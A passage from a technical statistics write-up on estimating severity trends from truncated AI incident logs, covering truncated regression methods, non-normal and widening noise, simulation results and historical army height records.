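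The theorem therefore guarantees nothing for a log of a few hundred cases, but such a log may still reveal a range of scores that the rule leaves out. If a range should contain 3% of the logged cases, the chance that it is empty in a log of 300 is about 1 in 9,000. For a range that should contain 1%, the chance is 5%, and since there are many such ranges, some will be empty by chance. An analyst could discard only the gaps that are too large to be accidental, refit, simulate again from the new line and check whether the same gaps stand out. The theorem does not cover this procedure, but it would be a sensible use of the idea, and the paper's simulation suggests that the method can do far better than its bound.

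The scores also have to be fine-grained enough for gaps to be informative. If reviewers give only whole numbers, the algorithm would discard the intervals between them, which are empty only because of rounding.

Early years with very few logged cases are less of a problem for the 2026 algorithm than for the 2021 algorithm for unknown variance, because the 2026 algorithm only needs the average survival probability over all cases to be above a minimum. Adding two earlier years with means of 1 and 2 to the running example would lower that average only from 23% to 14%.

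The algorithm still requires enough variation among the logged cases, and Kouridakis and colleagues prove that every algorithm does. In their example, the log keeps only scores between −1 and 1, and one group of cases has a mean either far above or far below that range. Hardly any case from the group enters the log, so we cannot tell from the log which it is. In an incident log, the group might be a type of AI system whose incidents are almost never recorded.

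### When the noise variance is unknown as well

Fixing the noise variance at 1 assumes that the analyst knows σ and can rescale the scores accordingly. A truncated log does not record σ, and a wrong value distorts the slope, as earlier examples showed.

Unlike the regression theorems, the theorems about normal distributions allow both the logging rule and the variance to be unknown. Kontonis and colleagues estimate the full covariance matrix of measurements that are recorded only if they fall in an unknown set of limited complexity, and Lee and colleagues do so with a faster algorithm. If dates and scores are jointly normal, the slope β can be computed from the inverse of that matrix. The inverse's diagonal entry for score is 1/σ² and its entry for date and score is −β/σ², so the slope is minus the second divided by the first. Lee and colleagues use this inverse for their regression result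 with 1/σ² set to 1, but the theorem about normal distributions doesn't require that value.

A single cut-off is a straight line on a chart of score against date, and the region on the logged side of it is called a half-space. The line may slope, so half-spaces also cover a cut-off that rises at a steady but unknown rate. Lee and colleagues have an algorithm for half-spaces whose running time is polynomial in d and 1/ε. It finds the direction of the line from the third moments of the logged cases, which measure skewness. A normal distribution has no skewness, and cutting it along a straight line creates skewness only at right angles to the line. *Smoothed Analysis of Learning from Positive Samples* extends efficient estimation to sets built from any fixed number of half-spaces, which includes several intervals of scores. In June 2026, *Fast algorithms for learning a Gaussian under halfspace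 truncation* gave a faster method for a single half-space, with the best possible sample size.

The drawback is the assumption about dates, which requires the number of all cases, logged or not, to follow a bell curve over time, or a section of one if the log covers a limited period. Incidents that track the release of new AI systems need not follow such a curve, and a truncated log is not enough to check whether they do without a record of exposure. Kouridakis and colleagues avoid this assumption but fix σ. None of these theorems covers the case where the set of intervals and σ are both unknown and the dates follow an arbitrary pattern.

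## Noise that is not normal

Most of the estimates so far assume that the noise is normal. In a truncated log, inferring the mean of all cases from the logged scores depends on the shape of the upper tail, and under one common shape the inference is impossible. Econometricians have developed estimators that don't assume normality, but most of them require typical cases to score above the cut-off, which is unlikely in an incident log.

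### An exponential tail

Suppose that the upper tail of the noise is exponential. Beyond some point, the chance that the noise exceeds a value x is then K exp(−x/m), for constants K and m. If the trend line is far enough below the cut-off that only this tail enters the log, the chance that a logged case exceeds the cut-off by more than e is

K exp(−(c + e − μ)/m) / K exp(−(c − μ)/m) = exp(−e/m)

The mean μ cancels, so logged scores are distributed as c plus an exponential variable with mean m, wherever the rest of the population lies. Under normal noise, the excesses over c grow as the trend line rises. Chen (2005), in *Nonparametric Identification and Estimation of Truncated Regression Models*, points out that the exponential case is a problem even when the trend is known to be a straight line, because observations from the exponential part of the tail carry no information about the slope.

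The table repeats the running example with three kinds of noise, each with a standard deviation of 1. The Laplace distribution consists of two exponential tails back to back. Student's t distribution, here with 3 degrees of freedom, produces extreme values more often than the other two.

| Noise | Cases logged, of 1,000 (years 0, 1, 2) | Mean score in the log (years 0, 1, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 23, 159, 500 | 5.37, 5.53, 5.80 |
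| Laplace | 30, 122, 500 | 5.71, 5.71, 5.71 |
| Student's t | 20, 91, 500 | 6.14, 5.75, 5.64 |

As true severity rises, the logged scores stay the same with Laplace noise and fall with Student's t noise. They fall because the few cases that reach the cut-off from far below tend to overshoot it by a lot. So the earlier result, that the logged mean moves in the right direction but too slowly, depends on the noise having a thinner tail than an exponential distribution.

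If an analyst fits a truncated normal distribution to the Laplace log, the fit will move towards the exponential limit that del Castillo described, where β/σ² and 1/σ² both approach zero. The estimated slope is the ratio of the two, so it could be almost anything.

A record of exposure would let us recover the trend. Under an exponential tail, the survival probability grows by a factor of exp(β/m) a year, so with constant exposure the logarithm of the count rises by β/m a year. In the Laplace log, this logarithm rises by 1.41 a year and the mean excess m is 0.71, so their product is the true slope, β = 1. Seismologists are in much the same position, because earthquake magnitudes are close to exponential above the detection limit.

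One way to check the shape of the noise is to divide the standard deviation of the excesses by their mean, which gives 1 for an exponential distribution. Under normal noise, the ratio for year 0 is 0.91, but an estimate from 23 cases has a standard error of about 0.2, so the two shapes are hard to tell apart. In year 2 the ratio is 0.76 and there are 500 cases, enough to rule out an exponential tail. That result applies to year 0 only if the noise had the same shape in both years.

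### Comparing cases that both dates could have logged

The slope can be estimated without knowing the noise distribution if that distribution is the same at every date and its tail is not exponential. *Nonparametric Estimation of the Slope of a Truncated Regression* (Bhattacharya, Chernoff and Yang, 1983) gives a method for a known truncation point, developed for a dispute in cosmology about Hubble's law. The method is to try a slope, subtract the trend from the scores, and check whether the residuals at different dates look alike.

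The range of noise among logged cases differs by date. In the running example, where noise is normal, a case needs noise of at least 2 to enter the log in year 0 and at least 0 in year 2. Discarding the year 2 cases that could not have entered the log in year 0 corrects for this. If the trial slope is 1, an equivalent case would have scored 2 points less in year 0, so only year 2 cases scoring at least 7 remain. On average there are 23 of them, with a mean score of 7.37. Subtracting 2 gives 5.37, which matches the year 0 mean.

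With a trial slope of 0.5, the analyst would keep the 159 cases from year 2 that score at least 6 and subtract 1 from each score. Their mean is then 5.53, higher than in year 0, so the trial slope is too low. Under exponential noise, every trial slope would pass this check, because the excesses over 6 or 7 have the same distribution as the excesses over 5.

Ying, Yu and colleagues (2017), in *Regression analysis of doubly truncated data*, write the comparison out for pairs and extend it to cases that each have their own known lower and upper limits. With a single lower cut-off, write r = y − bt for the residual under a trial slope b. Two logged cases are comparable if both residuals exceed c − bt at the earlier of the two dates. The estimate is the b that solves

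Σ (tᵢ − tⱼ) × sign(rᵢ − rⱼ) = 0, over comparable pairs

At the true slope, the two members of a comparable pair are equally likely to have the larger residual, so the sum is zero on average. This removes the bias without requiring a formula for the noise distribution.

If the noise in the running example is normal, the large-sample standard error of the slope is about 0.26, only slightly larger than the 0.21 for the likelihood that assumes normality. But 96% of the comparable pairs from different years come from years 1 and 2, since year 0 has so few cases to compare. A very steep trial slope also leaves so few comparable pairs that the sum is close to zero whether or not the slope is right. Ying and colleagues have to assume that their criterion is lowest only at the true slope, which they say generally cannot be verified.

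The noise scale remains unknown. Once the slope is fixed, the residuals show the shape of the noise above the lowest value ever logged, but not below it. They also don't show where the mean lies on that curve. Chen notes that without further assumptions about the noise, an analyst can learn only how the mean differs between dates. The analyst could therefore say how fast severity was rising but not what share of cases went unlogged.

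Chen's own estimator measures the same shift between dates through the hazard, which at a given score is the density there divided by the share of cases that score higher. A cut-off does not change the hazard of the scores above it, and a rising mean moves the whole hazard curve to the right. The size of the move can be identified unless the curve is flat, as it is for an exponential tail, or repeats at regular intervals. If dates vary continuously and the trend is continuous, only flatness is a problem. In *Semiparametric estimation of a truncated regression model*, Chen and Zhou also use the whole distribution of logged scores, whereas many earlier methods used only a few averages.

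### Restoring symmetry

*Symmetrically Trimmed Least Squares Estimation for Tobit Models* (Powell, 1986) gives an estimator that allows the spread of the noise to change from case to case, but the noise must be symmetric around zero with a single peak. Truncation removes the lower tail, so the estimator removes a matching piece of the upper tail. If the mean at some date is 6 and the cut-off is 5, the log lacks every case more than 1 point below the mean, so the analyst also drops every case more than 1 point above it. The remaining scores, from 5 to 7, are symmetric around 6, and least squares works again.

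The analyst does not know the mean in advance, so the fitted line itself has to decide which cases to trim. Simply repeating the two steps until they agree is not safe, because a line that excludes every case also satisfies the equations. Powell instead minimizes

Σ (y − max{(y + c)/2, α + βt})²

whose lowest point, in a large sample, lies close to the true line. The single peak matters here. With noise spread evenly over a range, many different trimming points would leave a symmetric band, and the data could not show which was centred on the mean.

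The method discards any case whose predicted mean lies below the cut-off, because a band centred on that mean would contain no logged scores. In the running example, this removes years 0 and 1. In year 2 the mean equals the cut-off, so the band has no width and none of the 682 logged cases contributes.

If the log ran for two more years, with means of 6 and 7, trimming would leave 683 cases between 5 and 7 in the first year and 954 cases between 5 and 9 in the second. With normal noise, the slope between the two years would have a standard error of about 0.08, compared with 0.045 if the office had logged all 2,000 cases. Powell's method would be useful for such a log, but it would measure the trend only after typical incidents had become severe enough to log. Using it also requires knowing the cut-off for each case, and Powell found no way to extend it to models in which something other than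 the score determines what is recorded.

Myoung-jae Lee's *Mode regression* (1989) fits a line to the peak of the distribution instead of its mean. Cutting off the lower tail does not move the peak if the peak is above the cut-off. The original version picks the line whose surrounding band, of fixed width, contains the most cases. According to *Regression towards the mode* (Kemp and Santos Silva, 2010), this line follows the peak if the noise has one peak and is symmetric within the band's width. If the noise is skewed in the same way at every date, the line is off by a constant amount but its slope is still right.

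The 1989 estimator had no theory of its sampling error. *Quadratic mode regression*, also by Lee, replaced the all-or-nothing band with one that gives more weight to cases near its centre. With this change, the error shrinks as 1/√n and standard errors can be calculated. The quadratic estimator generally requires a weaker form of symmetry than Powell's. The R package *truncSP* implements Powell's estimator and the quadratic version of Lee's for a fixed truncation point.

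Lee's method fails on an incident log for nearly the same reason as Powell's. *Kernel Mode-Based Regression under Random Truncation* warns that when the truncation point passes the mode, the mode of the remaining data shifts or disappears. In the running example, the logged scores are densest at the cut-off in all three years. An analyst who mistook that peak for the population's peak would conclude that severity had not changed.

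### Weighting by the number of cases at each date

*Weighted and two-stage least squares estimation of semiparametric truncated regression models* (Khan and Lewbel, 2007) first estimates a density, then uses it in weighted least squares to estimate the coefficients. The noise can have an unknown distribution, and its variance can change in unknown ways. A simple version for an incident log shows how weights can remove the bias.

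In a log that covers a very long period with constant exposure, the cases that score between 5 and 6 include every noise value in its true proportion. If the trend rises by a point a year, cases with noise of +2 fall in this range for one year, and cases with noise of −2 fall in it for one year, four years later. Every other noise value also gets exactly one year in the range, so the noise is unrelated to the score. The analyst can then regress date on score instead of score on date. The slope of that line is 1/β, and the dates scatter around it with a standard deviation of σ/β, so the fit also gives the noise scale.

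When exposure changes, each logged case needs a weight of one divided by the number of cases, logged or not, that occurred around its date. That number can't be recovered from the dates in a truncated log, because the number of logged cases at a date is the product of exposure and the unknown probability that a case exceeds the threshold. An AI developer that knows how often its systems ran could calculate the weights if a constant share of runs produced a case.

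The period also has to be long enough. For noise between −3 and +3 to pass through the range from 5 to 6, the mean must climb from 2 to 9, but in the running example it stops at 5. Finally, the noise must not depend on the date. Its spread may differ between types of system, but if it widens over time, the true proportions no longer hold.

| Method | Assumption about the noise | Must the mean rise above the cut-off? | Noise scale |
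|---|---|---|---|
| Bhattacharya and colleagues | Same distribution at every date, without an exponential tail | No | Not estimated |
| Powell | Symmetric with one peak; the spread may change | Yes | Not estimated |
| Lee | One peak, symmetric near it | Yes, by at least half the band's width | Not estimated |
| Weighting by exposure, as above | Same distribution at every date | Yes, and it must also start well below | Estimated from the scatter of dates |

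When typical cases fall below the log's threshold, only the first method is useful, and it requires the noise to have the same distribution every year.

### A spread that widens over time

That condition may well fail for AI incidents. If people put AI systems to more varied uses, the worst incidents can get worse and the mildest milder while the average stays the same. In the following history, the noise is normal, the mean is constant and the noise scale grows.

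| Widening-spread history | Year 0 | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score of all cases | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Noise scale | 1 | 1.25 | 1.65 |
| Cases logged, of 1,000 | 23 | 55 | 113 |
| Mean score in the log | 5.37 | 5.53 | 5.80 |
| Standard deviation in the log | 0.34 | 0.47 | 0.69 |

The logged means are the same as in the running example, where the true mean rose by a point a year. The standard deviations differ a little (they were 0.34, 0.45 and 0.60), but a truncated regression with a single noise scale handles the difference incorrectly. Even with unlimited data from this history, it would estimate a noise scale of nearly 1.6 and a slope of about 2 points a year. Bhattacharya and colleagues' method would also estimate a rising trend, because it treats any growth in the excesses as growth in the mean.

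The mistake matters little to someone who only wants to know how common very severe incidents have become. In year 2, about 1.2 cases per thousand score 8 or more in this history, compared with 1.35 in the running example. But the typical case differs between the two histories, so they would lead to different forecasts if the spread stopped growing.

Hurd (1979), in *Estimation in truncated samples when there is heteroscedasticity*, studied what happens when the truncated likelihood assumes a single noise variance but the variance differs between cases (heteroscedasticity). According to Amemiya's *Advanced Econometrics*, Hurd worked out what the estimates converge to as the sample grows. One design mixed two groups with the same mean but different variances. In another, the noise scale was correlated with the explanatory variable, as it would be if the spread of severity grew with the date.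 Hurd found extremely large errors in some versions of the second design, and they would remain however large the sample.

If the noise is normal, the model can in principle let the noise scale σ change over time, because the logged scores at each date determine σ for that date. But this makes the slope estimate much less precise. In the running example, the standard error of the slope rises from 0.21 to about 0.7 if σ can change linearly over time, and to 0.95 if σ can differ every year. A true slope of 1 would then be hard to distinguish from no trend.

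A yearly count of the unlogged cases solves most of this problem. With these counts, the standard error of the slope is only 0.09, even when each year has its own noise scale. The counts would also make the widening-spread history easy to recognize, because it logs 113 of 1,000 cases in year 2 instead of 500.

### Dropping normality and constant variance together

In *Nonparametric Identification and Estimation of Truncated Regression Models with Heteroskedasticity*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2017) drop both assumptions. They model each score as m(t) + s(t)ε, where the trend m and the spread s can be any smooth functions and only the distribution of ε stays fixed. They prove that both functions can be identified from truncated data, and they confirm in simulations that allowing the spread to change greatly reduces the bias when it does change.

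An exponential tail remains a problem in this model. If only that tail enters the log, the mean excess over the cut-off is proportional to s(t) and does not depend on m(t). A rise in logged severity would then reflect a widening spread, and we could not use it to tell whether the mean was rising. The estimators also average cases with similar dates, so they need many cases around each date, and an incident log has the fewest in its early years.

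Aliouche, Sadki and Benseradj (2026), in *Asymptotic Properties of the Location-Scale Regression Estimators for Left Truncated Data*, assume that each case has its own threshold, which is recorded whenever the case is. This is easier to work with than Chen and colleagues' model, in which the truncation mechanism is latent. Suppose incidents reach reviewers at random, and each reviewer has a personal cut-off and notes it with every incident they log. From the logged thresholds and scores, the analyst can estimate what share of reviewers would have logged a given score. A score that half the reviewers would have logged gets a weight of 2, since about half the cases like it are missing. The analyst can then estimate the mean and spread at each date from the weighted cases, without assuming that the noise is normal.

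This works only if the thresholds are unrelated to the severity and date of the case, and some are low enough to include even the mildest cases. A log with a fixed cut-off of 5 fails the second condition, because weighting cannot make up for a kind of case that never appears in the log. An office could meet this condition by having a few randomly chosen reviewers log everything they receive, which would provide the random sample of mild cases recommended earlier.

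Such a sample matters more if the noise may not be normal, because a count alone may then not be enough. *Nonparametric identification and estimation of a censored location-scale regression model* (Chen, Dahl and Khan, 2005) shows that even with censored data, the trend line is not identified at any date if it is always below the cut-off. The standard error of 0.09 therefore depends on the noise being normal in the part of the distribution that nobody scored.

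## What simulations show about sample size and error

The standard errors for the running example come from formulas that are exact only for very large logs. Simulations show how an estimator performs on smaller ones. The researcher generates complete data from a known population, deletes every case below a cut-off, applies the estimator to the rest and compares the result with the true value, usually many times. Published simulations suggest that the formulas are roughly right for a few hundred logged cases if the noise is normal. If the noise is not normal, the estimates can be wrong by much more than their standard errors indicate.

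### Recruits with a minimum height

A’Hearn and Komlos (2003), in *Improvements in Maximum Likelihood Estimators of Truncated Normal Samples with Prior Knowledge*, ran simulations for historians who work with the heights of army recruits. They drew heights from a normal distribution with a mean of 165 cm and a standard deviation between 6 and 8 cm, then imposed minimum heights from 150 to 167 cm. Each record held 250, 500 or 1,000 men above the minimum, and they repeated every combination 2,000 times. The heights had no trend over time, so the simulations tested only estimates of the mean.

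Mean squared error measures the accuracy of the estimates in these simulations. It is the average squared distance from the true value, which equals the squared bias plus the variance. Its square root is a typical error in centimetres. The table shows this typical error divided by the noise scale, 6.86 cm, so that the results can be applied to other kinds of score.

| Cut-off | Share of men above it | Error with 250 men | With 500 | With 1,000 | With 250 and the true σ supplied |
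|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 159 cm (0.87σ below the mean) | 81% | 0.13σ | 0.09σ | 0.06σ | 0.08σ |
| 163 cm (0.29σ below) | 61% | 0.25σ | 0.17σ | 0.11σ | 0.10σ |
| 165 cm (at the mean) | 50% | 0.34σ | 0.23σ | 0.15σ | 0.11σ |
| 167 cm (0.29σ above) | 39% | 0.48σ | 0.32σ | 0.20σ | 0.11σ |

When σ is unknown, raising the cut-off from 159 to 167 cm, an increase of a little more than one noise scale, multiplies the mean squared error by more than ten. For 250 men and a cut-off of 167 cm, the simulated error is about a fifth larger than the 0.40σ given by the large-sample formula. With 1,000 men, the two agree closely.

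The largest error in the study is 4.0 cm, or 0.54σ, for 250 men, a cut-off of 167 cm and a noise scale of 7.5 cm. The 3.5 cm error mentioned in the paper's text is for a noise scale of 8 cm. In theory the error should grow with the noise scale, so the larger error at 7.5 cm suggests that a few wild estimates dominated the average.

The paper also lists the squared bias as 0.000 in all 90 combinations where σ was unknown. With errors of several centimetres, chance alone would usually produce a larger figure in 2,000 runs. The zeros were therefore probably derived from theory, not from the runs, so we can't use them to judge whether small samples make the estimate too high or too low.

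These cut-offs are all low compared with the one in the running example, which is two noise scales above the mean in year 0. By the large-sample formula, an analyst would need about 3,500 logged cases from such a year to estimate its mean as precisely as 250 recruits allow with a cut-off of 167 cm.

### Whether to fix the noise scale

The last column of the table shows how much an analyst gains from knowing σ. Historians have some idea of σ because the standard deviation of men's heights varies little between modern populations. A’Hearn and Komlos therefore tried fixing σ at 6.86 cm, a modern figure, while the true value ranged from 6 to 8 cm. With σ fixed, estimation means finding the population mean that would produce the observed mean above the cut-off.

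If the noise scale, σ, is fixed at an assumed value when it is really 7.5 cm, and the cut-off is 167 cm, the estimated mean height is about 1.5 cm too high, whether the sample has 250 men or 1,000. But fixing σ also reduces the variance of the estimate. A'Hearn and Komlos conclude that fixing σ is better than estimating it if the assumed value is within about 0.5 cm, or 7%, of the truth, except in large samples with a low cut-off.

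Large-sample theory gives a more general rule. Suppose that the log estimates σ with a standard error s, and that it estimates the quantity of interest, such as the slope, with a variance V. Let ρ be the correlation between the two errors. If the analyst instead fixes σ at a value that is wrong by δ, then

mean squared error with σ fixed ≈ V(1 − ρ²) + ρ²Vδ²/s²

This is smaller than V whenever |δ| is smaller than s. Fixing σ is therefore better if the outside value is more accurate than the estimate from the log. This rule gives the better method in about 85 of the 90 combinations that A'Hearn and Komlos simulated.

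In the running example, s is 0.085, so an analyst should fix σ only if an outside source gives it to within about 8.5%. A source for heights could reasonably be that accurate. Reviewers invent the scale for incident severity, so nobody knows its σ that precisely unless the office scores some of its unlogged cases. Even then, combining those scores with the log in one likelihood is better than treating the resulting σ as exact.

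### A complete record, truncated on purpose

Jacobs, Katzur and Tassenaar (2004), in *On the efficiency of estimators in truncated height samples*, tested estimators on real heights instead of simulated ones. They used records from the Dutch province of Drenthe, which measured nearly all its conscripts between 1826 and 1860, including those below the army's minimum of 157 cm. The records cover 23,378 men in 35 yearly cohorts. Jacobs and colleagues removed the men below the minimum, estimated each cohort's mean height from the rest, and compared it with the mean of the full cohort.

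| Method | Average error | Cohorts whose true mean lay outside the 95% interval | Yearly changes with the wrong direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of the remaining heights | +3.12 cm | – | 9 of 34 |
| Truncated likelihood, σ estimated | +1.28 cm | 21 of 35 | 12 of 34 |
| Truncated likelihood, σ fixed at its value for all cohorts together | −0.41 cm | 3 of 35 | 9 of 34 |
| Truncated likelihood, σ fixed at each cohort's own value | −0.26 cm | 3 of 35 | 7 of 34 |

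If the intervals were accurate, about two of the 35 true means would lie outside them. When σ was estimated, 21 did, probably because the heights were not normally distributed. They had a long lower tail, which Jacobs and colleagues attribute to malnutrition and childhood disease. The truncated likelihood assumes a symmetric distribution, so it underestimated the number of short men and therefore put the mean too high and σ too low.

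The simple mean of the remaining heights was much further from the truth, but it got the direction of yearly changes wrong less often than the likelihood with σ estimated. It also captured the overall decline in height but understated its size. If an analyst only wants to know whether scores rose or fell under a constant cut-off, correcting for truncation may make the answer less reliable.

Fixing σ worked well here because Jacobs and colleagues took its true value, 8.56 cm, from the complete data, which an analyst of a truncated record would not have. Had they used the modern figure of 6.86 cm, the estimated mean would have been about 1.4 cm too high, no better than estimating σ from the truncated data. A later version of the study, *On estimators for truncated height samples* (2008), also finds the normal-based estimates unsatisfactory. It proposes an estimator that uses the proportion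 and mean height of the conscripts below the minimum.

### The cost of wrongly assuming normal noise

Econometricians had already calculated how biased such estimates can be. *The Effect of and a Test for Misspecification in the Censored-Normal Model* (1979) reports that non-normal noise or unequal variances can bias them as badly as ignoring the truncation. In 1983 Arthur Goldberger calculated the bias for the simplest case, in which there is no trend and the analyst knows the variance but wrongly assumes normal noise. According to Amemiya, Goldberger tried Student's t, logistic and Laplace noise, and the bias was largest with Laplace. Arabmazar and Schmidt (1982), in *An Investigation of the Robustness of the Tobit Estimator to Non-Normality*, found that the bias was larger when the variance was unknown.

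The same calculation for Laplace noise with a standard deviation of 1 gives the following biases, which remain however many cases the log contains.

| True mean | Share of cases logged | Bias in the mean, σ fixed at 1 | Bias in the mean, σ estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 above the cut-off | 88% | −0.08 | −0.09 |
| 0.5 above | 75% | −0.25 | −1.3 |
| At the cut-off | 50% | −0.27 | No finite limit |
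| 1 below | 12% | +0.73 | No finite limit |
| 2 below | 3% | +1.73 | No finite limit |

When nearly nine tenths of cases enter the log, the shape of the noise hardly matters. When only three quarters do and σ has to be estimated, the estimated mean is 1.3 noise scales too low. Once the true mean is at or below the cut-off, the log contains only the exponential tail of the noise. If σ is fixed, the estimated mean is then always 0.27 below the cut-off, wherever the true mean is, so the estimates stay flat even if the true mean is rising. If σ is estimated, the fit diverges towards the exponential limit.

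When the mean is at the cut-off, knowing the number of unlogged cases prevents most of this error. The Tobit estimate uses that number and is only 0.07 too low in this case, even though it also assumes normal noise and estimates σ.

### Tests of the newer algorithms

Daskalakis and colleagues tested their 2021 algorithm on 1,000 simulated cases with two explanatory variables, each spread evenly between −5 and 5. They deleted the negative scores, about half of the total, and varied the noise variance from 1 to 20. The earlier algorithm for known variance did best when they supplied the true value, but its results were wrong when they supplied the variance estimated by ordinary regression. The 2021 algorithm had to estimate the variance and still came close to the best results, as did the older R package truncreg.

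Another simulation used ten explanatory variables and increased the number of retained cases from 10 to 5,000. The error shrank towards zero, as the theory predicts. However, estimation is much easier in this design than with an incident log. The ten variables together contribute ten times as much variance as the noise, so nearly three quarters of the retained cases have an expected score more than one noise scale inside the logged range. Truncation barely affects these cases, and the coefficients can be estimated well from them. In the running example, by contrast, the yearly means vary less than the noise does, and none of them is above the cut-off.

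Daskalakis and colleagues also tested the algorithms on 500 real measurements of air pollution beside a road in Oslo, which they truncated themselves. They raised the cut-off from 1 to 4 and treated the ordinary regression on all 500 measurements as the truth. The new algorithm and truncreg performed similarly. At high cut-offs the errors of both became erratic, sometimes falling as the cut-off rose. The researchers suspect that the truncation was too severe and that the model did not fit the data. These explanations are hard to separate with real data, because a poor fit in the upper tail matters more as the cut-off rises.

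Kouridakis and colleagues (2026) simulated a case in which the logging rule was unknown. They drew ten explanatory variables from a mixture of five normal distributions and logged only scores that fell in one of five intervals. Over ten repetitions, their algorithm approached the true coefficients almost as fast as one that was given the intervals. Estimates from ordinary regression and from an algorithm given the wrong intervals stayed far from the true coefficients.

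The account of the simulation doesn't include a sample size, so it doesn't show how well the method would work on a log of a few hundred cases, even with σ known.

### Logs of 50, 500 and 5,000 cases

The next table applies the large-sample formulas to three sizes of log, assuming normal noise with σ = 1 and a known cut-off. The rows for the running example keep its mix of dates. The recruit simulations suggest the true errors are somewhat larger at 500 cases and perhaps much larger at 50.

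| Typical error | 50 logged cases | 500 | 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, if it lies 0.29 below the cut-off | 0.89 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| Mean, if it lies 2 below the cut-off | 4.0 | 1.3 | 0.40 |
| Slope in the running example (true value 1) | 0.78 | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| Noise scale in the running example | 0.31 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| Least-squares slope in the running example | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

With 50 cases, truncated regression is no more accurate than ordinary least squares. The least-squares slope is badly biased but varies little from sample to sample. Truncated regression removes most of that bias, but its estimates vary a great deal. When the trend is flatter, least squares is less biased, so truncated regression needs more cases to outperform it.

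Political scientists face the same choice. *Selection Bias in Comparative Research* (Hug, 2003) discusses incomplete data on new political parties, protests and ethnic conflicts, and uses simulations to find when a variant of the Tobit model improves the results. Even when the log is small, the least-squares slope is not trustworthy, because its confidence interval is narrow and in the wrong place. An interval of about ±1.5 around the truncated estimate at least reflects how little information the log contains.

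A log of 500 cases is large enough to distinguish a slope of 1 from no trend, but barely large enough to distinguish it from a slope of 0.5. Outside information about σ is worth using at this size if it is accurate to within 10%, and at 5,000 cases if it is accurate to within 3%.

In a log of 5,000 cases, wrong assumptions matter more than sampling error. For instance, entering a cut-off of 4.9 instead of 5 causes an error of about 0.4 in the slope, which is five times the standard error at this sample size. However, if the 5,000 entries are repeated reports of only 500 incidents, with nearly the same score each time, the log is about as informative as one with 500 entries. None of these simulations included repeated reports.

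Analysts also cannot use simulations to determine which population produced a real log. In a simulation of the running example, truncated regression would recover a slope of 1, with a typical error of 0.21. A simulation of the constant-severity history, in which the office becomes more selective as cases multiply, would produce practically the same logs and estimates. The typical error would then be about 1, because the true slope in that history is 0.

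## Trends recovered from truncated records in other fields

Economic historians have been estimating trends from truncated records since the early 1980s. They use the average adult height of a generation as a measure of its childhood nutrition and illness. Many of the measurements from before the twentieth century come from armies, most of which rejected short men. The minimum height changed with the need for recruits, and recruiting officers applied it loosely. Historians still disagree about what these records show, but for a few places they can check some of their estimates against records that include the short men.

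### Raising the cut-off until the estimates settle

The samples in Trussell and Wachter's *Estimating the Covariates of Historical Heights* (1984) contained some men below the official minimum height and too few above it, with the shortage in some cases extending nearly to the mean. The official minimum was therefore the wrong cut-off, so Trussell and Wachter chose a higher one and discarded everyone below it. If the chosen cut-off is too low, the shortage of short men just above it makes the estimated mean too high and the estimated σ too small. They raised the cut-off an inch at a time until the estimates stopped changing.

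In practice, the estimates never settle completely, because each increase in the cutoff height, below which records are discarded, leaves fewer men in the sample. Trussell and Wachter therefore raised the cutoff only until the fitted distribution placed more than 28% of the population below it. They then estimated the mean using that cutoff and cutoffs one inch lower and higher, and took the median of the three estimates.

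| Discard everyone below | US Army, 1850 | Swedes born 1800–09 | Swedes born 1850–59 | Swedes born 1880–89 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody discarded | 67.86 | 67.39 | 68.15 | 68.01 |
| 65 inches | 67.28 | 66.77 | 67.81 | 67.50 |
| 66 inches | 66.34 | 65.38 | 67.00 (chosen) | 66.39 (chosen) |
| 67 inches | 66.55 (chosen) | 65.55 (chosen) | 66.89 | 65.04 |

In the American sample, moving the discard point from 65 to 66 inches lowers the estimated mean height by 0.94 inches, and moving it from 66 to 67 inches raises the estimate by 0.21 inches. To judge these changes, an analyst needs their standard errors. Each step keeps a subset of the previous men, so if the model is right, the variance of the change is roughly the variance of the later estimate minus that of the earlier one. The first change is about four standard errors, and the second is less than one. The army apparently took too few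 men between 65 and 66 inches tall, while the heights above 66 inches fit a normal distribution.

The height estimates for Swedes born in 1880–89 keep falling as the discard point rises, by 1.1 inches at one step and 1.35 at the next. We can't tell whether the second fall is real, because only 365 men remain with a discard point of 67 inches and the resulting estimate has a standard error of about 1.4 inches. The direction of the long-run trend depends on the discard point. Swedes born in the 1880s appear an inch taller than those born in the first decade of the century if it is 66 inches, but half an inch shorter if it is 67.

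The chosen estimates also imply that Swedes became 0.6 inches (1.5 cm) shorter between the cohorts of the 1850s and the 1880s. But according to *Problems of Sample-selection Bias in the Historical Heights Literature* (Bodenhorn, Guinnane and Mroz, 2013), militia records that cover nearly all Swedish men from 1820 on show no decline except a half-centimetre dip in the late 1830s. The estimated fall is only about one standard error, so chance could explain it.

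Raising the cut-off and repeating the estimate can reveal that a log is incomplete near its lower edge. If the estimates keep changing as the cut-off rises, however, this check cannot identify the cause, because assuming the wrong distribution for the noise also makes them change. Trussell and Wachter could rule out a wrong distribution only by relying on outside knowledge that adult heights are normally distributed. They write that the problem would be insolvable without such structure.

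### Comparing means above the highest requirement

*Estimating Trends in Historical Heights* (Komlos and Kim, 1990) presents a method for estimating the direction of change in average height, but not the average itself. The analyst finds the highest minimum height that the army enforced at any time in the period, discards everyone below it in every year, and compares the means of the remaining men. *How to (and How Not to) Analyze Deficient Height Samples* (Komlos, 2003) applies this to the French army, which lowered its minimum from 62 to 60 French inches between 1740 and 1762. The method therefore uses a cutoff of 62 inches for the whole period from 1716 to 1789, even though this discards many of the later measurements.

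The mean height of the recruits left after truncation overestimates the population mean by a wide margin in every year, but if the cut-off and σ are constant, it rises whenever the population mean rises, as the formula μ + σλ(z) implies. The relevant cut-off is the minimum height actually enforced, which may differ from the one in the regulations. Komlos recommends finding it by drawing a histogram of about 500 men for each period, with separate histograms for wartime and peacetime and for cavalry and infantry. In an Argentine sample, many recruits were recorded at exactly the minimum height, evidently because officers had rounded them up, so the analysts had to truncate the sample one unit higher.

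If only the direction of the trend matters, a crude comparison of the truncated samples' means does better than the full truncated likelihood. Komlos reports simulations by Markus Heintel in which the population's mean height rose, usually from 165 to 166 cm, with a standard deviation of 6.5 cm. With 500 men in each sample, comparing means found the right direction 91% of the time, and the truncated likelihood found it 74% of the time.

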